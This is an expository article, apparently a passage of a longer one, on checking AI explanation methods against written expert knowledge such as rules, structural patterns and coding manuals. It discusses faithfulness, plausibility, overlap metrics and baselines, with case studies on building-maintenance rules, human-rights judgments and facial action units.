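# Checking AI explanations against written expert knowledge when no experts are available

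## Background: explanations, and what they can be checked against

A neural network uses thousands or billions of learned numbers to turn an input into a prediction, and a person reading those numbers learns almost nothing about why it made a given prediction. An explanation method, or explainer, takes a model and an input and reports what the output depended on. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explainer at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Evaluating an explainer is harder than building one, because nobody can look up the correct explanation.

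One way to check an explanation is to ask specialists whether it makes sense. When specialists are too few or too expensive, researchers turn to codified knowledge, which is expert knowledge already written down in a form that others can apply without the expert, such as a legal rule, a chemical pattern, a database entry or a clinical criterion. Applying codified knowledge to a particular case gives a reference explanation, meaning the parts of the input, or the reasons, that should matter according to that knowledge. Researchers can then measure how closely the explainer's output matches it. How much a good match shows depends on the model and the rule as well as the explainer, and an invented example helps to distinguish their effects.

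### Three kinds of explanation

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag patients who may have an infection. The model computes a score by adding 0.6 points for each degree of body temperature, 0.02 for each heartbeat per minute, 0.1 for each thousand white blood cells per microlitre, and 2 if the patient is in ward 7, where surgeons happen to send patients with infected wounds. Under the hospital's written protocol, staff should suspect infection when a patient shows two of three signs: a temperature above 38 °C, a heart rate above 90, or a white-cell count above 12 thousand. One patient in ward 7 has a temperature of 38.5 °C, a heart rate of 100 and a white-cell count of 9 thousand. The reference explanation is temperature and heart rate, because those are the two signs that meet the protocol.

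An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. Shapley values, a popular kind, come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a model that only adds up weighted inputs, one common version of this value is the feature's weight times the difference between this patient's value and the average. Suppose the average patient has a temperature of 37, a heart rate of 80 and a white cell count of 8 thousand, and one patient in ten is in ward 7. Temperature then gets 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, heart rate 0.4, white cells 0.1, and the ward 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is more than the three clinical readings combined.

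Other explainers look inside the model. If the hospital replaced its simple sum with a neural network that reads the whole chart, the network would compute many intermediate numbers between input and output. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are patterns that recur from patient to patient and seem to stand for something. One pattern might grow strong whenever the chart mentions a catheter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, point out that such a concept keeps its meaning across inputs, whereas the importance of one pixel usually means something only for the picture it came from. Researchers can use codified knowledge as a catalogue to check whether a feature corresponds to anything that experts have already listed.

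The remaining kind of explanation is a written reason, such as "flagged because of fever and a fast pulse". A language model may write one to explain its own answer or to describe the output of another explainer. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) examines the second case by splitting the text into single claims and checking each one. Such text can be wrong because the other explainer's attribution is wrong or because the language model misdescribes it.

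### Faithfulness, plausibility and rule agreement

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. The practice described here measures rule agreement, which is how closely an explanation matches the reference explanation.

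An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. The cases are clearest when the weights on the three clinical readings are zero, so that the model's output depends only on the ward.

- The explanation "ward 7" is faithful. A doctor finds it baffling, and the protocol does not mention wards.
- The explanation "a three-day-old surgical wound and a catheter" is plausible, and most nurses would nod. The model has no input for either, and the protocol lists neither.
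- The explanation "temperature and heart rate" agrees with the protocol. The model ignores both readings, and the doctor on duty is unconvinced, knowing that the patient came straight from an exercise session, which raises both. The protocol makes no allowance for exercise.

It is easy to build a useless explainer that scores perfectly on rule agreement. A program could print the signs the protocol counts for each patient without examining the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the general principle that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It also recalls a finding that some explainers produce the same output after researchers randomise the model's weights, so their output reveals nothing about the model. This randomisation test would catch the protocol-printing program, but Nauta and colleagues note that an explainer that passes it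 may still be wrong.

Tests of faithfulness mostly change something and observe the effect on the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests written reasons by comparing the influences a language model lists for its answer with the actual ones. It distinguishes omissions, which leave out a real influence, from false attributions, which credit something that had no influence. Written reasons need this scrutiny because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), language models tend to produce explanations that are more plausible than faithful.

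These tests can also disagree with one another. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction holds when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when those inputs are deleted. Suppose a hospital model flags any patient who is in ward 7 or has a fever, and a patient meets both conditions. The explanation "ward 7" fully passes the sufficiency test, because the ward alone raises the flag, but completely fails the comprehensiveness test, because the fever raises the flag without it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that these two measures, and a third that compares attributions with actual changes in output, can each rank the same pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They took this as a sign that "faithful" can be defined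 in several ways, and that the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will misdescribe it somewhere.

### The explanation, the model, the rule and the world

The explanation, the model, the written rule, and the patient's actual infection status can each disagree with the others. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, and rule agreement is how well it matches the rule. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's predictions match whether patients are infected. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) distinguishes it from descriptive accuracy, which is closely related to faithfulness. The rule can also be right or wrong about infections. Scoring rule agreement assumes, without testing, that the model follows the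 rule.

Using rule agreement to judge an explainer depends on that untested link. If the hospital model follows the protocol, then the protocol describes the model, and an explanation that matches it is faithful. If the model relies on the ward instead, a matching explanation describes the model falsely, and a closer match means a worse explainer.

High accuracy does not show whether a model follows the intended reasoning. Nauta and colleagues describe a check that uses a dataset built so that the model should follow a known line of reasoning, and they advise reporting near-perfect accuracy to justify assuming that it does. *AttributionLab* (2023) rejects this inference because a model can be right on every example and still have learned to ignore features that determine the label. Its designers therefore build both the data and the network by hand. The hospital example shows why *AttributionLab*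 is right. If the patients in ward 7 were exactly those who met the protocol, a model that read only the ward would be right every time. Accuracy becomes informative once the data include feverish patients in other wards and healthy ones in ward 7.

A match between an explanation and a rule is evidence about the world only if the rule is right and the explanation method describes the world at all. Some methods do, more or less by design. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from the records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. One version of Shapley values gave body mass index no importance. Another version, which divides credit among correlated features, gave it some. An explanation of the second kind could match a medical rule about body mass index perfectly and still misdescribe the model.

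Each version has a valid use. In a simulated drug study, 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response, and the credit-sharing version recovered more of the 40. The version tied to the model's own inputs did much better for loan applicants who wanted to know what to change. Resetting the features it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far faster than resetting those the other version ranked highest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the user cares about the model or about the process behind the data. Anyone who checks an explainer against a rule has to make the same choice before interpreting the score.

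### Why an explanation and a rule may disagree

Suppose the explainer returns "ward 7" and the protocol's answer is "temperature and heart rate". The model may have used the clinical readings, in which case the explainer is wrong. Or the explainer may be right and the model may be using a shortcut, a pattern that lets it predict well without the evidence specified in the protocol. Nauta and colleagues cite a well-known example, an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow would score poorly against an outline of the animal, even though it correctly shows what the classifier relied on.

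A reader cannot tell from the explanation alone which of these has happened. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with two heatmaps (attributions drawn as colours over an image) for a picture that a model labels as a bird. The odd-looking heatmap could come from a sound model and a faulty explainer, or from a flawed model and a faithful explainer. With the sensible-looking one, the model and explainer may both be sound, or both may have failed in ways that hide each other, as when the ward-only model is paired with the program that prints the protocol.

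The rule may also be flawed. A reference explanation is imperfect if it omits things that matter or includes things that don't. For example, the invented protocol counts only high temperatures, but some infected patients have low ones. If a model has learned to flag those patients and the explainer reports this faithfully, the explanation will be right even though it disagrees with the protocol. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, complains of a vicious cycle in which people call explanations incorrect simply because they differ from human expectations, when the model may work in an unexpected way.

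A faithful explanation of a good model can also disagree with correct expert knowledge. Suppose one make of thermometer in the hospital reads a degree too high. The make has nothing to do with infection, but a good model will use it to correct the temperature. A faithful attribution will therefore give the make some importance, although no clinical protocol will mention it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such an input a suppressor. They give the medical example of a disease that depends on blood pressure and not on age, where the model still needs age because normal blood pressure changes with it.

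The effect can be large. In one example from Haufe and colleagues, one feature carries the signal plus noise, and the other carries only noise that is correlated with the first feature's. The best linear model gives the second feature a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ relative to the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the variances used in their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is enough to give the uninformative feature a slightly larger weight in absolute value. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who sees such a feature ranked high may wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy, but concedes that the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate. This is a difficulty for rule-based checks because the protocol can be entirely correct about infection and still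 omit inputs worth using.

### Where the practice sits among kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations help experts do the real task better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people simplified tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation, or identifying what would have to change to alter the output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a formal proxy for explanation quality.

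Checking explanations against written rules belongs to the functionally grounded level because a program does the comparing, although the rules come from experts. The approach is attractive because expert studies are so expensive. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues examined, 22 per cent included a study with human subjects, and 23 per cent of those used domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, consider automatic measures most appropriate once human studies have validated the kind of explanation in question, and they leave open which proxies suit which real tasks. By that standard, even a rule written by experts needs evidence that agreement with it goes along with what experts find useful or correct.

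Nauta and colleagues call this practice "alignment with domain knowledge". Their review divides the quality of explanations into twelve properties, and they place the comparison of an explanation with an expected one under coherence, which is accordance with prior knowledge and beliefs, rather than correctness, which is faithfulness to the model. They stress that such a comparison tests the explanation against expectations and not against the model, so a coherent explanation can be incorrect and a correct one incoherent. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise treat fidelity to the model as the foundation of any evaluation and would consider plausibility only after it. Most of the comparisons in Nauta and colleagues' review use annotations, such as boxes that people drew around objects in images. A written rule can produce a reference for a case that nobody has annotated, so the comparison takes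 less work and is easier to repeat, but it still tests the explanation against expectations.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would keep human-provided answers out of faithfulness testing, because those answers reflect what people think the model *should* do. Their objection is strongest when nobody knows how the model works, and much weaker when researchers have independent evidence that the model follows the rule or have built the model so that it must. Nauta and colleagues list a test for the second case under correctness, in which researchers run the explainer on a transparent model whose reasoning is known and check whether the explainer recovers that reasoning.

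## Expert panels and written knowledge compared

Studies of explanation methods often leave out specialists, even in medicine, where they are the intended users. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 studies of explainable AI in cancer. Of these studies, 83 per cent did not involve clinicians, 73 per cent left them out of system design, and 87 per cent did not rigorously assess the explanations.

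Heart research looks similar. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) found 213 studies that applied an explainer to cardiac data, most of which did not evaluate the explanations. Only 23 asked experts to evaluate them, and eleven of those did not report how many experts they asked. Of the other twelve, four relied on a single expert, and the largest panel had 13 members.

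Cost is one reason panels stay small. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had legal experts examine ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights and could not afford more, because the annotation already cost thousands of euros. Finding out what specialists look for is also slow. For *From Queries to Criteria* (2025), researchers gave astronomers a chatbot for searching the literature, logged 368 queries over four weeks, and interviewed 11 users. That study was about judging a chatbot's answers, not explanations of a model, but collecting experts' own criteria for explanations takes the same kind of work.

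### Forms of written knowledge

Written expert knowledge comes in several forms, and a program derives a reference explanation from each in a different way. All of these forms contain human judgement, some of it hard to spot.

Decision rules are the most direct form of written knowledge. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 118 rules that engineers wrote for building equipment such as boilers and chillers. One set of conditions describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. A program can test any chiller against these conditions, and when they hold, the reference explanation is the off status and the power reading. The thresholds reflect somebody's judgement that 5 kilowatts and three hours are enough to worry about. If a rule requires C and either A or B, *DiagnosticIQ* splits it into "A and C" and "B and C". A machine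 that meets all three conditions then has two reference explanations, and the evaluator must choose whether to accept either one or require both.

A structural pattern describes an arrangement of parts. For example, chemists associate a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring with damage to DNA, so a program can search a new molecule for that arrangement and mark the atoms. Someone first has to decide how much of the surrounding molecule belongs to the pattern.

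Curated annotations are notes that specialists attach to known items, such as a database entry recording that one stretch of a protein binds a metal. The program looks the item up. If the item is missing, the program has to use the entry for a similar one, and a person decides how similar it must be. Curators also decide what evidence is good enough for an entry. Even official records need interpretation. Namazov and colleagues re-examined a dataset of human rights cases that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019. Its training portion listed 3,549 cases as non-violations, but only 652 of them were. Most of the rest were inadmissible applications, in which the court had never ruled on whether a violation occurred.

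Some knowledge is hard to write as a rule. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, point out that even experts can struggle to specify mathematically which features matter. They worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine on a score for how well a group of features fits expert knowledge. Scoring criteria like these can be applied to whatever the explainer produces, so there doesn't have to be a single right answer. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extend the idea to written explanations. Which criteria to use, and how much weight to give each, is still a matter of opinion.

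Stored expert annotations are the closest to a panel, because experts judge a set of cases once and other researchers reuse the judgements. In *SancScreen*, by Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues, specialists in financial sanctions rated each of 19 features in 753 transactions from −3 (strong evidence for stopping the payment) to +3 (strong evidence for letting it through). The dataset has no reference explanations for its other transactions, which number about a million. *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, by Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, uses general ratings instead of ratings for individual cases. Specialists in making tissue paper agreed on a low, medium or high importance for each feature. They rated the raw paper's sideways strength "low" for predicting the bulk of the product and "medium" for predicting its resistance. These ratings can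 be applied to any new roll of paper, but they are the same for every roll.

The experts in *SancScreen* knew the correct decision for each transaction and rated the features in light of it, without reference to any model. If a model wrongly stops a payment, the ratings reflect reasons for letting it through, so a faithful explanation of the model's mistake will not match them.

The results are hard to interpret for a related reason. Jakobs and colleagues compared several explainers with the ratings, and those that came closest measured importance against an imaginary transaction in which every feature is zero. Most of the features are yes-or-no indicators, and this method gives no importance to a feature that is already zero. The researchers suspect that this explains much of the close match. The same explainers were among the worst at giving zero importance to a feature that the experts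 had called irrelevant in 96 per cent of cases. Jakobs and colleagues concluded that the models sometimes used this feature, in which case the explainers were correct where they differed from the experts.

Researchers also compare explanations with published findings without deciding in advance which findings count. This was the most common kind of evaluation in the cardiac studies that Salih and colleagues reviewed, and only one study reported that its explanations contradicted earlier work. Experts were more critical, finding only a partial match in 12 of the 23 studies that consulted them. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers may pick the publications that suit their results. Researchers have much less room to do this if they set a rule for which findings count before anyone runs the explainer.

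### What each does better

Every study that uses a panel has to find and pay one, whereas rules take a lot of work to write but very little to apply. Ten specialists developed the *DiagnosticIQ* rules over seven years. A new rule took about half an hour to code and considerably longer to test and document. The specialists wrote the rules to save energy and maintenance hours, but De Silva and colleagues could later use a program to generate 6,690 test questions from them. A small panel can also help to correct scores based on rules, which makes more use of its few judgements.

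Rules are also more repeatable, because a program that applies them gives the same reference explanation every time, while experts differ. When Namazov and colleagues trained their legal annotators, agreement on whether single text fragments supported the court's finding was 0.73 for one explainer and 0.53 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a program also repeats any mistake in its rules.

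Experts seem better suited to unusual cases than written rules, which cover only what their writers foresaw. Of the 118 maintenance rules, 55 concern air handling units, one concerns fans and one concerns lighting. An engineer can reason about a machine that no rule mentions. But a panel that sees only a few dozen cases will rarely see an unusual one, so this advantage matters little unless researchers choose such cases on purpose.

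Rules can specify exact thresholds without specifying the relative importance of each factor. For example, the infection protocol in the hospital example only counts signs. Experts can grade importance, as they did for *SancScreen*, but they may disagree about how much detail an explanation should contain.

Written knowledge also goes out of date. The maintenance rules grew from 18 to 118 through 11 major updates, and a score against one version may not hold for the next. Experts keep up with their field without waiting for a new edition. An old rule book, though, lets later readers see what standard the evaluators applied.

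Experts' clearest advantage is their knowledge of context, as with the hospital doctor who knew that the patient had been exercising. In *DiagnosticIQ*, specialists also supplied context by helping to write a short description of the equipment for each question. When De Silva and colleagues removed these descriptions but kept the rules' conditions, three language models lost between 8.6 and 10.2 percentage points of accuracy, so the conditions alone evidently left out important information.

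### Maintenance rules and five engineers

*DiagnosticIQ* allows a more direct comparison because it used both experts and rules to examine language models' reasoning. Each question gives the conditions that triggered a rule and asks for the likely cause or repair. Five experts read 27 rationales written by one model, Mistral Large, and rated them from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for relevance to a technician's work.

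The ratings were mostly favourable. De Silva and colleagues report about 85 per cent consensus at a cut-off of 8, although an appendix puts agreement between pairs of experts at about 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.22 to 0.28. They call this moderate, but elsewhere in the paper they call a similar statistic of 0.40 fair. High agreement is compatible with a low kappa because people who give mostly high marks will often agree by chance. One unusual rater accounted for much of the spread.

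De Silva and colleagues then used the rules to find a problem that these ratings had not revealed. They reversed the comparison signs in the conditions, so that "above 5 kilowatts" became "below 5 kilowatts", and added the option "None of the above", which was now the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the old answer 63 per cent of the time and the correct one 21 per cent. None of the eight models chose "None of the above" more than 24 per cent of the time. The team checked the altered questions by hand, which reduces the risk that a vague repair, such as recalibrating a sensor, still made sense after the reversal.

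The comparison does not show that the rules caught what the experts missed. Mistral Large, whose rationales the experts read, was not among the eight models, though two smaller Mistral models were and did badly. The experts also saw only unaltered questions. They might well have objected to a rationale that recommended the old repair for reversed conditions. The rules had the advantage of letting a program alter thousands of questions in a controlled way, which would be impractical for five engineers to do by hand.

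One expert's comment shows that checking against written knowledge also has a weakness. A question described a pump whose motor output equalled its daily average while the pressure was well off target. The model's rationale cited nearly every condition in the rule, so a check that counted conditions would have scored it highly, but an expert gave it 2 out of 10. The model had taken the constant output as a sign of normal running, whereas the rule was meant to identify a motor that should have been changing speed and wasn't.

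The choice of experts also matters. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and got 45 per cent right on average. All nine failed 12 questions that the people who wrote the rules had classed as entry-level, and the four who reported direct experience with air handling units (AHUs) or chillers did no better than the rest. De Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions need specialist knowledge, which the rule writers had gained over 10 to 15 years in the field. That is plausible, but some of the official answers, such as "Larger AHU problem", may also be too vague or idiosyncratic for anyone else to reproduce. In either case, a panel of whichever experts are available may be a poor substitute for the people who wrote the rules.

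### Human rights judgments

Namazov and colleagues trained a language model to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They applied two explainers, MaRC and ISR, that pick out passages as the grounds for a prediction. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when deleted. ISR takes candidates from several attribution methods and, for each case, keeps those whose removal changes the prediction most.

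MaRC did well on the usual measures of faithfulness, scoring 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45. However, MaRC had an advantage because it optimises for those two properties directly. In another test, which deletes the same share of words for every explainer and retrains the model, ISR did better than MaRC, though neither came first.

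For the legal assessment, one expert read the facts of ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life, and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert saw only the passages extracted by the first expert and by both explainers, 30 sets in all. This expert judged whether each set supported finding a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines using twelve pilot decisions.

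ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine cases out of ten, and MaRC's in seven. Many were scraps such as "agreement . 7 . on", and the second expert dismissed one whole set as random words. With a single judge there is no way to measure disagreement, but few lawyers would defend fragments like these. The cause of the failures is unclear. The model may have relied on legally meaningless cues, or the explainers may have cut up sensible evidence in the wrong places. Namazov and colleagues also tried three language models as cheaper judges. The best reached a kappa of 0.40 with the second expert, but the confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.71, is too wide to justify relying on it.

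A simpler evaluation could have used the first expert's passages as the reference explanation and counted how many words the explainers' output shared with them. The study reports no such score, but its examples suggest that one would have overlooked incomplete explanations. In a Slovak case about the sale of a flat, MaRC selected only the words "in the course of the proceedings the applicant discovered". All nine words would count as correct because they fall inside a passage the first expert marked, but the fragment leaves out what she discovered. Because the first expert tended to mark whole paragraphs, stray dates and half-sentences within them would also count as matches. Omitting the word "not" from a fragment would barely lower its score.

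Counting words also means treating an explanation's value as the sum of its parts. In a training round that followed the pilot decisions, annotators judged fragments one at a time and found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues abandoned this approach because a fragment with little information on its own can be informative alongside others. The first expert's passages kept the order of events intact and were shorter than MaRC's, at 3,959 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 5,183. A word count would not measure that coherence, and it would penalise an explainer that established the same violation from different paragraphs, which the second expert could have accepted.

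## Measuring how well an explanation matches the reference

Evaluators score explanations against a reference by counting shared words or by using at least half a dozen other methods, and the choice of method can change which of two explanations ranks higher. None of these scores tests faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that even perfect overlap with the reference does not show that an explanation is faithful.

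### The main scores

Suppose a model takes ten features as input and a written rule names features 1 to 4. These four make up the reference, R. Explanations A and B each distribute a total weight of 1 over the ten features.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

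Some scores use the weights directly, while others use a set of selected features, S. Here, S contains the four features with the largest weights: 1, 5, 6 and 7 for A, and 5, 1, 2 and 3 for B. In the formulas, N is the number of features in a set, R∩S contains the features in both sets, R∪S contains those in either, and aᵢ is the weight of feature i. The chance column gives the average score after randomly shuffling an explanation's weights among the ten features.

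| Score | Formula | Question | A | B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | N(R∩S) / N(S) | How much of the selection belongs to the reference? | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Recall | N(R∩S) / N(R) | How much of the reference did the explanation select? | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union | N(R∩S) / N(R∪S) | How closely do the two sets coincide? | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Pointing game | 1 if the largest aᵢ is in R, otherwise 0 | Is the top feature in the reference? | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
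| Mass inside | sum of aᵢ over R / sum of all aᵢ | How much of the weight falls on the reference? | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | share of pairs, one feature from R and one from outside, in which the R feature has more weight (ties count half) | Do reference features outrank the others? | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | correlation between the two sets of ranks | Do the explanation and the reference order the features alike? | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0 |

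A wins the pointing game but loses on every other measure. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the game for photographs, where an explainer's score is its hits divided by its hits plus misses. Only the highest point counts, so the game suits a user who will check just one feature. The same paper contains a real example of such a reversal between two versions of one explainer. The "contrastive" version pointed correctly 85.1 per cent of the time on one photo collection, against 79.3 per cent for the plain version. When the task was to draw a box around the main object in another collection, the contrastive version failed 57.0 per cent of the time, against 38.7 per cent for the plain version.

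Mass inside is a kind of precision, so an explanation that put all its weight on feature 1 would score a perfect 1.00 while leaving out three quarters of the reference. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of questions about computer-drawn scenes, defends this property on the grounds that a network may recognise an object from part of its surface. That is reasonable for pictures, but recall matters more for a rule with several necessary conditions, such as the hospital protocol that requires two signs, because if either sign is missing there is no reason to flag the patient.

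AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every reference feature with every other feature, which makes 24 pairs here. In A, feature 1 outranks all six other features, features 2 and 3 outrank three each, and feature 4 ties with three. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 13.5 out of 24. AUROC can make an explainer look better than it is when the reference is a small part of a large input. If 10 features out of 1,000 belong to the reference, an AUROC of 0.95 still means that about 50 other features outrank the typical reference feature. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software that tests explainers on artificial time series and also offers the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the top of the ranking.

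Rank correlation adds little to AUROC when the reference only divides features into relevant and irrelevant. It is more useful when the reference has grades, like the low, medium and high ratings that specialists gave for tissue paper.

### Thresholded and continuous versions

The result depends on the choice to select four features. If the evaluator selects only the top feature, A has a precision of 1 and B has a precision of 0. With two features, they tie at one correct feature each. With three, four or five, B leads, and with five it includes every feature in the reference.

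*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with disturbances in electric power signals, removes this choice by selecting exactly as many points as the reference contains. Precision and recall are then equal, and intersection over union is always p/(2 − p), where p is the precision, so the first three rows of the table give the same information. Matching the sizes also hides over-highlighting, because an explanation that spreads its weight over fifty features is cut down to the size of the reference before scoring.

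Continuous versions of the scores use every weight and need no threshold. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) gives both thresholded and continuous forms of the common scores. Its continuous pointing game raises each weight to a power α before computing the mass inside. The result equals ordinary mass inside when α = 1 and approaches the original pointing game as α grows. In the example, B leads A by 0.76 to 0.65 at α = 2, but A leads B by 0.79 to 0.74 at α = 3.

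The continuous intersection over union is the sum of min(aᵢ, rᵢ) divided by the sum of max(aᵢ, rᵢ), where rᵢ is 1 for reference features and 0 for the rest. It needs no threshold, but it depends on the scale of the weights, which the evaluator still has to choose. B scores 0.18 if its weights sum to 1, but 0.71 if the evaluator rescales them so that the largest is 1.

Choices like these have been mistaken for progress. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues re-examined methods that train a network only on labels such as "duck" and then use its attributions to draw a box around the object. Published accuracy on a set of bird photographs had risen from 49.4 per cent, for a method called class activation mapping, to 62.3 per cent. But researchers had used different thresholds, rescaling methods and amounts of box data for tuning. When Choe and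 colleagues gave every method the same tuning data and its own best threshold, none of the five newest improved much on class activation mapping. They recommend tuning on a small annotated set that does not overlap with the test set. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) also estimates the threshold on held-out images.

### Chance levels and other baselines

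A's mass inside is 0.50, only slightly more than the 0.40 that a uniform explanation would get by giving every feature 0.10. *READ* (2026), a study of explanations for video models, uses the same baseline for both the peak score and the mass score, setting the chance level to the share of the input that the reference covers. A simple correction is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which turns A's 0.50 into 0.17 and B's 0.78 into 0.63.

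A's top four features include one correct feature, fewer than the average of 1.6 from random picking. B's include three, but random picking would get at least three 12 per cent of the time, so a single case is weak evidence even for B.

Random picking is also a weak baseline. In the original pointing game, always pointing at the middle of the picture scored 69.5 per cent on the first photo collection. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method for tracing a network's output back to individual pixels, scored 68.1 per cent with one of the networks. Easy cases obscured much of the best explainer's advantage over pointing at the middle, which was about 16 percentage points overall but about 30 on a harder subset, where the object was small and shared the picture with other kinds of object.

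*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) uses edge-detection filters and networks with random weights as stricter baselines for medical scans with mapped lesions. An explainer that cannot beat an edge filter may only be detecting edges. For a table of patient data, a comparable baseline would list the same features for every patient, namely those the protocol cites most often.

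### Face regions from a coding manual

Research on facial expressions shows that the size of the reference can change how a whole study's results are interpreted. The Facial Action Coding System, a manual that Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, divides expressions into "action units", such as wrinkling the nose (AU9) or raising the upper lip (AU10). Psychologists combine the units to identify emotions or pain. Each unit involves a particular part of the face, so the manual can supply a reference region for any model that detects that unit.

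Finzel, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition*, turned these descriptions into image regions. Software located 68 landmarks on each face, and the team joined some of them into polygons around the area relevant to each unit, similar to the regions used in earlier work. They ran layer-wise relevance propagation on two neural networks and measured the share of positive relevance inside each polygon, counting only images in which the network had correctly detected the unit. For one network, they also scored the same explanations against rectangular boxes from an earlier study.

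The shape made a large difference for AU4, which lowers the brow. The box contained 0.579 of the relevance, but the polygon contained only 0.118. For AU10, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.350 and 0.339. Finzel and colleagues conclude that relevance for AU4 spreads well beyond the proper area, which the coarse boxes had hidden.

Part of that drop is due to region size, because a smaller region captures less of any explanation, including a uniform one. A score of 0.118 would be about four times the chance level if the AU4 polygon covered 3 per cent of the picture, but no better than chance if it covered 12 per cent. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for region size and suggest a weighted score. The near-tie for AU10 is ambiguous for the same reason, because the network may have found the right area or the box and the polygon may be about the same size.

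Their other network detected AU25, the parting of the lips, fairly well on the test videos, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.69, but only 0.036 of the relevance fell inside the polygon. For AU10, the F1 score was 0.19, but the share inside was the highest, at 0.239. As with the classifier that relied on snow, the explainer may still be right about AU25, because action units often occur together and a network can detect one from evidence elsewhere on the face.

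### Changing the evaluation while keeping the explanations

Karagoz and colleagues studied such choices systematically. They used two artificial datasets, of flat and solid shapes, and two medical ones, of brain scans and chest scans. From each outlined region they derived four references: the region itself, its boundary, a box around it, and a single point or small marker at its centre. They applied four explainers:

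- Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up that sensitivity on a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas using the network's later layers.
- Guided Grad-CAM, which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM.

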